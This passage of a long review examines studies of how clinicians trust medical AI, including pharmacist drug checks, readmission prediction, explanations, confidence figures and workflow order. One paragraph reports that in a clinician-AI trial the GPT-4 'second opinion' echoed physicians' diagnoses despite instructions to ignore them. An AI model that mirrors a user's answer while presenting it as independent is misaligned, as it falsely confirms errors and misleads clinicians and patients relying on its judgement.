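| Right drug, AI advises rejecting | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

(Pharmacists working without AI saw a different set of images, so they have one figure for all wrong drugs and one for all right ones.)

There is little evidence for Lester and colleagues' conclusion that showing uncertainty protected pharmacists from advice to accept a wrong drug. Each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so 83.3% and 76.7% represent 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30. The difference would have disappeared if two decisions had gone the other way. The top row provides better evidence for the chart, because pharmacists who saw it caught more wrong drugs across 330 decisions in each group.

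However, when the AI correctly advised accepting a bottle, pharmacists who saw the chart rejected it 5.9% of the time, compared with 0.8% for the black-box group. The black-box group also made slightly more correct decisions overall (94.2% against 93.1%). Summing the rows shows that the pharmacists who saw the chart accepted about 16 fewer wrong drugs and rejected about 34 more correct fills. That is about two extra checks for each wrong drug caught, which is probably worthwhile.

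But nearly a quarter of the bottles in the experiment were wrong, a much higher share than in real pharmacies. The following estimates assume that 15 in 1,000 bottles are wrong and that the AI's advice is always right. At the rates in the table, a pharmacist who saw the chart would reject about 50 more correct fills per 1,000 bottles than one with the black box, and catch less than one more wrong drug. Compared with a pharmacist who had no AI, she would reject only about five more correct fills and catch two more wrong drugs. Whether the chart is worth having therefore depends on what it replaces. The estimates are rough, because pharmacists might well change their habits with an AI that was hardly ever wrong.

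The researchers think the chart made pharmacists more cautious by reminding them that the AI could be mistaken. But caution alone doesn't explain why, in the bottom row, those who saw the chart rejected fewer correct fills than the black-box group. They seem to have become more willing to disagree with the AI, whether it advised accepting or rejecting a bottle. Even so, pharmacists reported more trust in the uncertainty-aware AI overall. They were also faster with it, taking 7.6 seconds instead of 9.3 when the AI wrongly advised rejecting a bottle.

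### When the patient's recovery misleads the doctor

If no one catches an error, the patient's response to the drug might still reveal it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments, with 223 physicians, that tested whether doctors learn from such evidence. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

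The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

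| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians followed the labels from patient to patient and still believed them at the end. In the first experiment, this reduced the expected number of recoveries. At the rate the physicians gave the drug, about 14 of the 30 patients labelled less sensitive would have recovered, compared with 21 if all of them had received it.

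The physicians did not learn from the evidence that the AI was wrong, largely because their own decisions had shaped that evidence. They gave the effective drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others. On average, that produces 19 recoveries in the first group and 14 in the second, so anyone who only counted recoveries would think the AI was right. To discover the error, a physician had to compare only the treated patients, who recovered equally often in both groups.

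Physicians needed to compare treated and untreated patients to recognize the useless drug, but they left only six or seven of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated, which gave them very few to learn from. They saw about 16 people in that group take the drug and get better, compared with only about eight in the other group. Vinas and colleagues call this an illusion of causality, in which a frequent treatment followed by frequent recovery looks like a cure. They also suspect that automation bias discouraged physicians from questioning the label, and that confirmation bias led them to use the drug mainly where they expected it to work.

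Both average ratings for "highly sensitive" patients are close to 70, the recovery rate among treated patients. Some physicians may have misunderstood the question and reported that rate without subtracting the recoveries that would have happened anyway. This would partly explain their apparent belief in a useless drug, but not why they rated the same drug about 20 points lower in patients with a different label.

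In the first experiment, physicians also rated how reliable they thought the AI was, but their ratings did not predict how they gave the drug. It is also unclear whether the AI influenced them more than a human would have. The researchers had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public, and neither experiment included a group who believed that a human had assigned the labels.

It was also reasonable for the physicians to follow the label at first. The disease was imaginary, so they had no knowledge of their own to check the AI against, and nobody had told them it might be wrong. Doctors on a ward have more information about each patient, but learning is otherwise harder there because recovery may take weeks, patients differ in many ways, and one doctor may see only a few who need a particular drug.

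A hospital could pool the records of many doctors and compare treated patients with different labels. It would need some patients whose doctors had gone against the AI's advice, because if every doctor withheld the drug from everyone labelled less sensitive, the records could never show that the drug would have worked for them.

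## Readmission prediction

Before the 71-year-old woman with pneumonia goes home, software might calculate a 30-day readmission score, such as an estimated 30% chance that she will be back in hospital within a month. Unlike a dosing tool, the software doesn't recommend an action, so the ward team has to decide whether 30% is high and whether to keep her another day, book an early appointment, ask a pharmacist to go through her tablets with her, or do nothing extra.

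Hospitals want readmission risk scores mainly to decide which patients get extra help. Nguyen, Washington and colleagues (2021) report in *Man vs. Machine* that up to one in five hospitalised American adults have an unplanned readmission within 30 days. Since 2012, hospitals with too many readmissions have faced federal penalties. Programmes to prevent readmissions take a lot of resources and have only modest effects when hospitals apply them to everyone. The score therefore matters to the nurses and case managers who arrange follow-up care as well as to the discharging doctor.

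It is hard to tell from one patient's outcome whether a predicted probability deserved trust. If a patient with a predicted 30% risk is not readmitted, that does not make the prediction wrong, because 70 in 100 such patients should avoid readmission. To grade a score as right or wrong, researchers first have to choose a threshold and classify everyone above it as high-risk.

### Clinicians against a model

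Three measures describe how well a prediction separates patients who return from those who don't:

- Sensitivity is the share of returning patients whom the prediction labelled high-risk.
- Specificity is the share of non-returning patients whom it labelled low-risk.
- The C-statistic is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who returned had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect score 1. It does not depend on the threshold.

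Nguyen and colleagues compared clinicians' predictions of readmission with a model's at Parkland Hospital, a large public hospital in Dallas. On the day each patient was due to leave, clinicians rated the risk of readmission from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 4 and 5 as high-risk. They collected ratings from 106 clinicians, nearly all doctors, for 1,183 hospital stays. Afterwards they used the model to score each stay from 24 items in the health record, such as age, laboratory results and earlier admissions. The clinicians never saw these scores. The researchers also made a third prediction, using a formula that combined the clinician's rating with the model's score.

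In the study, 20.8% of stays led to a readmission. The lower half of the table applies the results to 1,000 discharges, assuming for simplicity that 200 patients return.

| | Clinicians | Model | Combined by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-statistic | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Sensitivity | 43.9% | 75.2% | 65.5% |
| Specificity | 79.0% | 48.9% | 66.7% |
| Returning patients found, out of 200 | 88 | 150 | 131 |
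| False alarms, out of 800 | 168 | 409 | 266 |
| Share of flagged patients who return | 34% | 27% | 33% |

A team that followed only the model would arrange extra care for 559 patients, 409 of whom would have stayed well without it. It would still miss 50 patients who are readmitted, about 19 of whom the clinicians had flagged. A team that followed only its own judgement would arrange extra care for 256 patients but miss 112 who are readmitted, about 81 of whom the model had flagged. Both teams would miss the same 31 patients.

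The combined formula finds 43 more returning patients than the clinicians do, but raises 98 more false alarms. Compared with the model, it finds 19 fewer returning patients and raises 143 fewer false alarms. A team without a formula could help every patient whom either the clinician or the model flagged. That would find about 169 of the 200 returning patients, but the study's figures imply roughly 450 false alarms.

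The clinicians and the model have equal C-statistics, so they rank patients about equally well. The model flagged more than twice as many people, largely because its threshold came from an earlier group of patients. With a higher threshold, it would have found fewer returning patients and raised fewer false alarms. The difference in flagging therefore doesn't show that the model is better at spotting patients who will return and the clinicians at spotting those who won't. The C-statistic of 0.70 is better evidence that the clinicians and the model each use information the other lacks, though even 0.70 means ranking three pairs in ten in the wrong order.

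Nguyen and colleagues had expected clinicians to predict readmission better than the model, because clinicians know things about a patient's home life that the record leaves out. But the model did slightly better when clinicians thought the main danger was a social problem, mental illness or substance abuse. Clinicians' confidence also didn't show when to trust them over the model. They scored 0.70 when they were confident and 0.59 when they weren't, but the model scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the same patients. Clinicians did better when they were confident because those patients were easier to predict, which helped the model too.

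The study asked no nurses, pharmacists or social workers, who might know more about how a patient manages at home. The 0.70 also came from a formula that gives each opinion the same weight every time, rather than from a team. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* found that people given AI advice often do worse than the better of the person and the AI alone.

### When the doctor meets the patient

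In *Effects of patients’ hospital discharge preferences on uptake of clinical decision support*, Cox, Leeds and colleagues gave people a prediction and observed how they used it. They wanted to know whether clinicians would neglect the tool or rely on it so much that they stopped listening to the patient.

Their tool gives discharge recommendations, not just risk scores. Each day it estimates a patient's risk of readmission if she left that day, and compares this with a target 10% below the usual rate for her operation. If the usual rate is 20%, for example, the target is 18%. An estimate of 21% then produces the recommendation "Do Not Discharge Patient". An estimate of 12%, with a margin of error reaching up to 16%, produces "Discharge Patient". If the estimate is below the target but the margin reaches above it, the tool leaves the decision to the physician.

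In the experiment, 38 third- and fourth-year medical students each looked after eight surgical patients. The patients were played by actors, but their records came from real patients. Each actor followed one of two scripts. Patients eager to leave walked the corridors and asked to go. Reluctant patients looked dishevelled, had no appetite and worried about being alone at home. Half the students had the tool as well as the records.

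Students kept patients in hospital for an average of 8.1 days with the tool and 8.8 days without it. Reluctant patients stayed about two days longer than eager ones. The table shows how often students discharged a patient on days when the tool recommended discharge, whether or not they could see the recommendation. The first row comes from an earlier experiment with records but no actors. *Fit as a Fiddle or Sick as a Dog*, a working paper on the same research by Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues, uses that experiment for comparison.

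| | Without the tool | With the tool | Difference (from unrounded figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 33% | 60% | 27 points |
| Eager patient | 51% | 58% | 7 points |
| Reluctant patient | 25% | 38% | 12 points |

The tool had much less effect when students talked to a patient, and the seven-point difference for eager patients could easily be due to chance. A later draft of the working paper, by Cox, Leeds and colleagues, shows the same pattern across all recommendations combined. The tool raised agreement from 63% to 78% when students saw only records, and from 59% to 63% when they also met an actor. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two experiments, and the earlier one took place in a computer laboratory and included qualified doctors in training. Some of the gap may therefore be unrelated to meeting a patient.

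The tool may also have kept eager patients from being discharged too soon. Early in the stay, students without the tool had more than five times the odds of discharging a patient with an eager manner, compared with decisions based on records alone. There was no such effect among students with the tool.

Cox and colleagues conclude that the students neither ignored the tool nor over-relied on it. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment could not really test the second. The researchers decided whether each discharged patient came back by a random draw based on the tool's risk estimate. The estimate was therefore correct by design for every patient, and no student could go wrong by following it. A reluctant patient was also no more likely to return than an eager one with the same record. On a real ward, a woman who can't eat and has nobody at home may well be at greater risk than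 her record suggests.

The students had a financial reason to resist advice to discharge patients. They earned $15 for each patient who was discharged and not readmitted, but nothing for shortening a stay, and waiting lowered the risk of readmission. There is almost no evidence about how they respond to advice to keep a patient in hospital, because the tool gave that advice for only one patient, on one day, and the students without the tool all kept that patient anyway. Four of the five researchers are also inventors on the tool's patent, so an independent trial would be welcome.

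### Having to give reasons

Cox and colleagues explain that the tool's recommendation was the default, and students who overruled it had to enter their reasons on a separate screen. In the earlier computer experiment, this version had a stronger effect on decisions than one that displayed the same information but did not require reasons.

Having to write down a reason for rejecting the tool's advice might make a student notice that she doesn't have one. It might also just be a nuisance, so that at the end of a long round she accepts the advice to save time. Agreement would rise in both cases, but judgement would improve only in the first. The researchers changed the default and added the request for reasons together, so nobody can tell which of the two mattered. A fairer test would ask everyone for reasons, including those who agree with the tool.

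In the experiment with actors, all the students who had the tool used this version, so the differences of 7 and 12 points include the effect of any pressure it created.

### Teaching a model to imitate its users

*Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*, a transplant study by Orfanoudaki, Saghafian and colleagues, found a much wider gap between clinicians and a model. The researchers trained the model on 1,537 kidney, liver and heart transplants at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona, where 23% of patients were readmitted within 30 days of the transplant. The model's C-statistic was 0.84. The researchers then asked 38 transplant and endocrinology staff to estimate the readmission risk for some of these patients, showed them the model's estimate, and asked again.

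The experts' C-statistic was 0.55 at first, little better than guessing, and 0.61 after they saw the model's estimate. The model scored 0.89 on the same cases. On average the experts moved only 36% of the way towards its estimate, so they missed most of the possible improvement. Transplant specialists moved 54% of the way and improved from 0.65 to 0.88, while endocrinologists moved 26% of the way and hardly improved.

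This may not be simple undertrust, because the experts saw only the data that the model had and never met the patient. The researchers did this to make the comparison fair, and they acknowledge that ward staff also act on visual signs and conversations. The experts also could not learn during the survey whether their estimates or the model's were better, although the opening page had told them how accurate the model was.

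Orfanoudaki and colleagues next built what they call a centaur, after the chess teams that pair a human with a computer. They wrote a simple formula that imitated the experts' first estimates, applied it to all the patients, and retrained the model with the formula's estimates as an extra input. The C-statistic rose from 0.840 to 0.864.

Surprisingly, imitating such poor forecasters helped. The experts paid attention to factors such as a history of diabetes and average blood sugar, whereas the model relied more on how much blood sugar fluctuated. But the imitation used only data the model already had, so the improvement can't have come from anything the experts knew that wasn't in the record, such as whether a daughter would be at home. Nguyen's formula is closer to teamwork because it used the judgement of clinicians who were treating the patient.

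### Hiding the doubtful predictions

If clinicians can't tell which predictions to distrust, a hospital could hide the doubtful ones. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) simulated this with emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and a Boston hospital. One model predicted whether a patient would return within 30 days. A second model, the auditor, looked for predictions that were probably wrong or highly uncertain, and the simulated clinician did not see those.

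The researchers took the clinicians' own decisions from the records and used rules to simulate how they would respond to the AI. A simulated clinician always accepted a warning about a patient who was elderly, took several medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had come in with a severe complaint, and had a 20% chance of accepting a warning about any other patient. Simulated clinicians never changed their decisions when the model predicted a better outcome than they did. The table gives C-statistics for Vanderbilt, using the auditor that looked for uncertainty. The artificial model looked up the right answer and gave it 95% of the time.

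| | Realistic model | Artificial model |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 0.905 | 0.906 |
| Model alone | 0.814 | 0.950 |
| Clinicians shown every prediction | 0.814 | 0.970 |
| Clinicians shown only the more certain ones | 0.914 | 0.926 |

Hiding predictions helped when the clinicians were better than the model and hurt when the model was better. In Boston, where the realistic model was again weaker than the clinicians, hiding the uncertain predictions was better than showing every prediction (0.916 against 0.821), but the clinicians did better still with no model (0.927).

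These figures are a poor measure of how accurately real clinicians predict readmission. About half the patients in the data returned, and the "clinician's prediction" was the recorded decision to admit someone or send them home, not a forecast. The simulated clinicians were also designed to accept every warning about a large group of patients, which makes a weak model look especially harmful and hiding its predictions look especially useful.

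Real clinicians would also notice when a prediction is missing. Brown and colleagues worry that people may ignore predictions that appear only some of the time, or trust them too much because they assume someone has already removed the bad ones. A nurse might also take a blank space to mean low risk, when it means the model has no reliable answer.

### Why outcomes are a poor teacher

To decide whether to hide its model's predictions, a hospital has to know whether the model predicts readmissions better than its clinicians do. Once staff act on a score, they can't tell whether it was right by waiting to see if the patient comes back, because their actions may have changed the outcome.

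Suppose the hospital in the 1,000-discharge example gives extra care to all 559 patients whom the model flags, and this prevents a third of their readmissions, so that 100 return instead of 150. The flagged group's readmission rate falls from 27% to 18%, below the hospital's previous overall rate of 20%. A manager who looked only at the 18% might conclude that the model had failed to identify high-risk patients and cancel a programme that had prevented 50 readmissions.

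The ward staff would find it no easier to judge, because they would see 459 flagged patients stay well and could not tell the 50 they had helped from the 409 who did not need help. All 459 would look like false alarms. Brown and colleagues describe a similar problem in emergency triage, where a patient whom staff rate as severely ill gets rapid treatment and recovers, so the rating looks wrong in the record.

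This problem may affect even the comparison at Parkland, where nobody acted on the model's scores because the researchers calculated them afterwards. A doctor who rated a patient 5 out of 5 may well have arranged an early appointment for her. If the appointment prevented a readmission, the doctor's rating counted as a false alarm. The clinicians may therefore have predicted readmission somewhat better than their 0.66 suggests.

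Feedback also arrives late and often reaches the wrong person. A patient may return after four weeks, when the junior doctor who discharged her has moved to another ward, or she may go to a different hospital. To count readmissions properly, Nguyen and colleagues had to search a database covering 80 hospitals within 100 miles. A ward doctor who hears only about patients who return to her own hospital will overestimate how often high scores are false alarms and how safe low scores are. Learning about readmissions was much easier for Cox's students, who received a message when a patient they had discharged was readmitted.

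A hospital that can afford extra care for only half its flagged patients could choose that half at random. The readmission rate among the patients who did not get extra care would show whether the scores were accurate, and comparing it with the rate among those who did would show whether the extra care worked.

### When nothing seems worth doing

Suppose two nurses don't act on a predicted readmission risk of 30%. The first may be undertrusting the model, because she thinks the patient's real risk is about 10%. The second believes the prediction but knows that the follow-up clinic has no appointments for five weeks, so her inaction isn't undertrust.

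Orfanoudaki and colleagues came close to measuring the second nurse's doubt. They asked their experts what they would change in a patient's hospital care if they knew the patient was at high risk. In 40% of responses, the experts said they would change nothing. Doctors gave this answer more often than nurse practitioners and other advanced practice staff (47% against 30%). The question took the high risk as given, so these answers can't reflect distrust of the model. Some experts may have thought the care was already as good as it could be, and others that the cause of the risk lay outside the hospital.

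Whether a score is worth acting on also depends on what the action costs and how often it works. Orfanoudaki and colleagues put the cost of a readmission at $27,000 and the cost of trying to prevent one at $2,000 to $4,000. The next table uses $27,000 per readmission and $3,000 per prevention attempt for the 1,000 discharges. The totals are only illustrative, because the costs are for transplant patients and leave out the value to patients of staying well.

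| Net saving if extra care prevents | Following clinicians | Following the model | Following the combined formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of readmissions | $420,000 | $348,000 | $577,500 |
| A quarter of readmissions | −$174,000 | −$664,500 | −$306,750 |

The predictions are equally accurate in both rows. If the extra care prevents half of readmissions, it pays for itself when a patient's risk is above 22%, and the average risk in all three flagged groups is higher than that. If it prevents only a quarter, the risk has to exceed 44%, and all three groups average well below that. In that case, even a team that trusted the model completely could decide, on cost alone, not to act on most of its warnings.

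A $50 phone call that prevented one readmission in twenty would pay for itself for any patient whose readmission risk is above about 4%. Even patients with low risk scores are readmitted 11% of the time, so the hospital could call everyone and would not need the score.

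## Ways to calibrate a team's trust

To calibrate trust, a hospital has to get its staff to accept more of an AI's correct advice and reject more of its wrong advice. Doing only one of these is much easier. A stern warning makes staff reject more advice, and an impressive demonstration makes them accept more, whether or not the advice is correct.

The clinician assessing the hundred thyroid nodules disagreed with the AI on 30 of them, and the AI was right on 20 of those. Suppose the hospital tells her one of three things about the AI. The effects of the first two messages are invented, and the third comes from the earlier example of the old ultrasound machine.

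| What the hospital tells her | Right advice accepted, out of 20 | Wrong advice rejected, out of 10 | Accuracy on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 7 | 84% |
| The AI makes mistakes | 6 | 9 | 80% |
| The AI beats most doctors | 18 | 2 | 85% |
| The AI misreads images from the old machine | 18 | 8 | 91% |

With the warning, she keeps two correct judgements she would otherwise have given up, but she misses six corrections. The praise raises her accuracy by a point, but she gives up eight correct judgements instead of three. Only the last message improves the results in both columns, because she learns from it which advice to doubt.

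A measure improves the calibration of a team's trust if it reduces either overtrust or undertrust without increasing the other. A measure that reduces one error but increases the other can still be useful if the AI is very accurate, or if one error does far more harm. But it changes how much people trust the AI without making them better at telling when they should.

After reviewing 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that researchers should aim for appropriate trust rather than simply more trust. One reason they give is that explanations can raise clinicians' trust in wrong recommendations as well as right ones.

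### Explanations

An explanation should help a person see where an AI's reasoning goes wrong. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026.

In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged from photographs whether each of 12 moles was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. An image model was right about 10 of the 12. Some participants saw only its prediction and a confidence figure. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar photographs with the same label, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

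| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All moles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Written explanations were better overall than the prediction alone only because the AI was right five times in six. They added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. On these figures, they would stop helping overall if the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

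GPT-4V wrote a justification for whatever the image model had predicted. When the model labelled a harmless but unusual mole as melanoma, GPT-4V's justification was that the two halves did not match. Xu and colleagues say that the explanations seldom invented signs but often cited features that were unclear or only partly present. A lay reader cannot tell how much such a feature matters. This can make the doctor's job harder too. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a patient who arrives convinced of an AI's wrong diagnosis, so the doctor has to talk the patient out of it as well as make the right one.

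In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a harder task. They saw photographs of skin diseases and typed as many as three diagnoses for each. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. AI advice raised this by 21.5 points, and wrong advice did almost no harm, whichever explanation came with it. The prediction alone helped most (25.8 points) and the written explanation least (17.7), though that difference could be due to chance.

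Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors. The evidence for this is thin, because the physicians would have got few of the cases right even without the AI's wrong advice. They saw about 380 wrong predictions, and at their unaided accuracy they would have diagnosed only about 44 of those cases correctly, spread over four kinds of explanation. A fairer test would use diseases that physicians usually recognise.

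The physicians also left much of the AI's correct advice unused. The AI was right in about 80% of cases, but the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 33% with its help. The correct disease was among their three diagnoses in about 60% of cases, so many of them may have added the AI's answer below their own.

Written explanations did help physicians match their confidence to their accuracy (the correlation was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). That could help a team, because colleagues often defer to whoever sounds most confident.

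The format of a written explanation also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone. The others saw advice from GPT-4 as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five diagnoses, or as a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the group without AI, by 12.2 points. The next table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI (for the list, its top entry).

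| Format | Diagnosis and explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning seems to pass the test, since radiologists accepted at least as much right advice with it as with the single diagnosis, and no more wrong advice. Spitzer and colleagues think radiologists could check the reasoning and spot its flaws. But that explanation doesn't fit well with the middle column, where radiologists accepted 94% of the right diagnoses that came with faulty reasoning, so the flaws can't have deterred many of them.

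The quality of the advice also differed between groups, because each format needed its own prompt. GPT-4's first diagnosis was right in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, 75% with the single diagnosis and 65% with the list, so the right-hand column compares different cases. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step group scored 94.0% and the list group 95.8%. The researchers also didn't record the radiologists' judgements before they saw the advice, so some who matched a wrong diagnosis may have made the same mistake unaided.

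The 80% figure for the list is still a reason for caution. Doctors learn to list possible diagnoses so they don't settle on one too soon, but Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five may look complete and discourage people from thinking of a sixth.

Better explanations may not solve the problem. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that in a study of chest images, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, higher-quality explanations made readers reject fewer correct suggestions but accept more incorrect ones. Lay people showed the same pattern with the moles.

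### Showing how sure the AI is

A confidence figure can reduce both overtrust and undertrust, because it varies from case to case. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and a doctor working alone is right in 70. The AI marks 60 of its answers as confident, and 57 of those are right. Of the other 40, only 23 are right. If the doctor follows the confident answers and decides the other 40 cases herself, getting about 70% of them right, she gets 57 + 28 = 85 right in total, more than either would alone.

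These methods depend on the AI's confidence being lower when it is more likely to be wrong. The endoscopists who judged an AI's steadiness by its flickering labels had such a signal, and the chart of probabilities in the pharmacist trial was meant to provide one. General-purpose models may not provide one. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compared three models with a panel of dermatologists. On 318 cases, the models' average confidence in their leading diagnosis was between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5, and it barely changed between cases the dermatologists found easy and cases they found hard.

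If a model reports nearly the same high confidence on every case, a clinic that sends only low-confidence cases to a human would miss most of the difficult ones. The confidence figure also doesn't help staff choose which advice to doubt, because it can only slightly raise or lower their trust in all of it. Before displaying confidence figures or hiding uncertain predictions, a hospital should check on its own patients that high-confidence answers are right more often than low-confidence ones.

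### Information or a recommendation?

Software could also just gather the facts a decision depends on, without recommending anything. Clinicians would then have no wrong recommendation to follow, though they would have to interpret the facts themselves, perhaps in seconds.

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend?*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran an online experiment in which 35 medical providers from six health systems made treatment decisions for patients with traumatic injuries. The providers had no AI, an AI's summary of the patient's information, or the summary and a recommendation. They were more likely to decide correctly with the summary and recommendation than with no AI.

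The researchers also found two obstacles. Recommendations trade accuracy against time, and in an emergency a better answer that arrives late may be useless. Providers were sharply divided over whether they wanted recommendations at all. A trauma team could easily contain both kinds of provider, so the same display might produce overtrust in one member and undertrust in another. Such a small online experiment can't establish how a team treating a real patient would behave, but it gives no reason to think withholding recommendations is automatically safer.

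### Who gives the first opinion

In the 2024 trial that found little benefit from GPT-4, physicians typed whatever they liked into it. Several of the same researchers then built a more structured version and tested it on the same cases. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial of clinician-AI collaborative workflows*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 physicians paste each case into a customised GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, using the usual references, and then pasted in the case and their answers for a second opinion. The AI could also show where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, and criticise both.

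Physicians who saw the AI's opinion before forming their own scored 85%. Those who formed their own first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI's. The AI alone averaged 87% (the abstract's 90% appears to be the median). The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

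The second-opinion group may have improved partly because they looked at the case again, since their final answers were compared with their own first answers. A control group that revised its answers without AI would show how much the second look helped. The physicians in Everett's study were also more used to AI than those in the 2024 trial. Only 8% had never tried a generative model, compared with 32% in the 2024 trial.

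After physicians saw the AI's second opinion, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The advice therefore did much more good than harm, but the trial didn't measure how well physicians resisted wrong advice, because the researchers planted no errors. The physicians who saw the AI's advice first recorded no judgements beforehand, so the correct judgements it displaced can't be counted.

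When the AI gave its opinion after the physician, the physician's answer unexpectedly influenced it, even though the model had been instructed to disregard that answer. Across the 58 cases examined, all three of a physician's diagnoses also appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time when the AI had seen the physician's answer and 3% of the time when it hadn't. An AI that repeats a physician's wrong diagnosis can falsely confirm it. Hospital software could avoid this by giving the AI only the case and hiding the AI's answer until the physician has committed to one.

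### What a recorded judgement buys

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's prediction. Half decided before seeing it, and half saw it at once and then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same with either order, for both lay people and physicians.

The paper nevertheless recommends that clinicians go first, because more participants became "deferential" when the AI went first. Among physicians with written explanations, the deferential share rose by 19 percentage points. But the paper counts people as deferential if they got every case wrong that the AI got wrong, which can happen without deference. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of getting two such cases wrong. The same flaw affects the finding that deferential people were less skilled to begin with, since less skilled people get more cases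 wrong anyway.

Some evidence also supports showing the AI's suggestion before people form their own judgement. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which early suggestions improved doctors' accuracy, while suggestions that came after doctors had formed a hypothesis had little effect. In the puzzle experiment, teams that agreed on an answer before seeing the AI's kept more of their own mistakes. Committing to an answer first may therefore protect correct judgements partly by making people less likely to change any judgement, including a wrong one, which would fail the test.

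Recording a judgement first is useful mainly because it lets a hospital measure both overtrust and undertrust. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe describes a variation that might also reduce stubbornness. The user gives a hypothesis, and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider instead of giving a verdict. Xu's paper did not test this version.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's takes time. In Everett's study, physicians spent an average of 688 seconds on a case when they answered first and 631 seconds when the AI answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the six physicians who departed from the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant. For a doctor with 20 patients, an extra 57 to 92 seconds per patient would add 19 to 31 minutes. Members of a hurried cancer team would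 have to record their views before the meeting, though they could all do so at the same time.

### Pauses and objections

Cognitive forcing designs make people stop and think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs on 199 online participants choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants liked the most effective designs least. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more, so these designs might not help the team members who need them most as much as they help others.

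A 30-second pause on each of a hundred nodules would take 50 minutes. If the clinician records her judgement first, the software could impose the pause only on the 30 cases in which she and the AI disagree, which would take 15 minutes. But there would be no pause on the five nodules that both got wrong. A team would probably also learn to use the 30 seconds for something else, much as staff click through alerts without reading them.

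A devil's advocate can give people reasons to object, which a pause alone does not. Chiang, Lu and colleagues, who had found that groups followed a crime-prediction program too readily, tested this approach in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024). A language model joined the group's discussion and argued against either the AI's recommendation or the majority's view. In some versions it replied to the members, and in others it only stated its objection. The researchers found some evidence that groups relied on the AI more appropriately when the language model argued against the AI's recommendation.

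Groups did not feel that it added much work, but perceived workload does not measure time spent. At a meeting with two minutes per patient, reading and answering even one objection could easily take half that time.

Whether a devil's advocate would help a clinical team depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI is right 95% of the time, an advocate that objects to every recommendation will argue for the wrong side in 19 cases out of 20. The team may start to ignore the advocate, or it may talk them out of following good advice, as dissenting AIs did in the experiment with panels. A hospital could use the advocate only when the decision is hard to reverse or when everyone has agreed unusually fast.

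### Briefings and feedback

The simplest thing a team can learn is what its AI can't do. Shaikh and Eppich recommend a briefing on the AI's role, scope and known limitations. The more specific the briefing is, the more likely it is to work. "It may have used yesterday's kidney results" gives a pharmacist something to check, unlike "always use your clinical judgement". Even after general training in AI, the physicians in Pakistan were misled by wrong recommendations.

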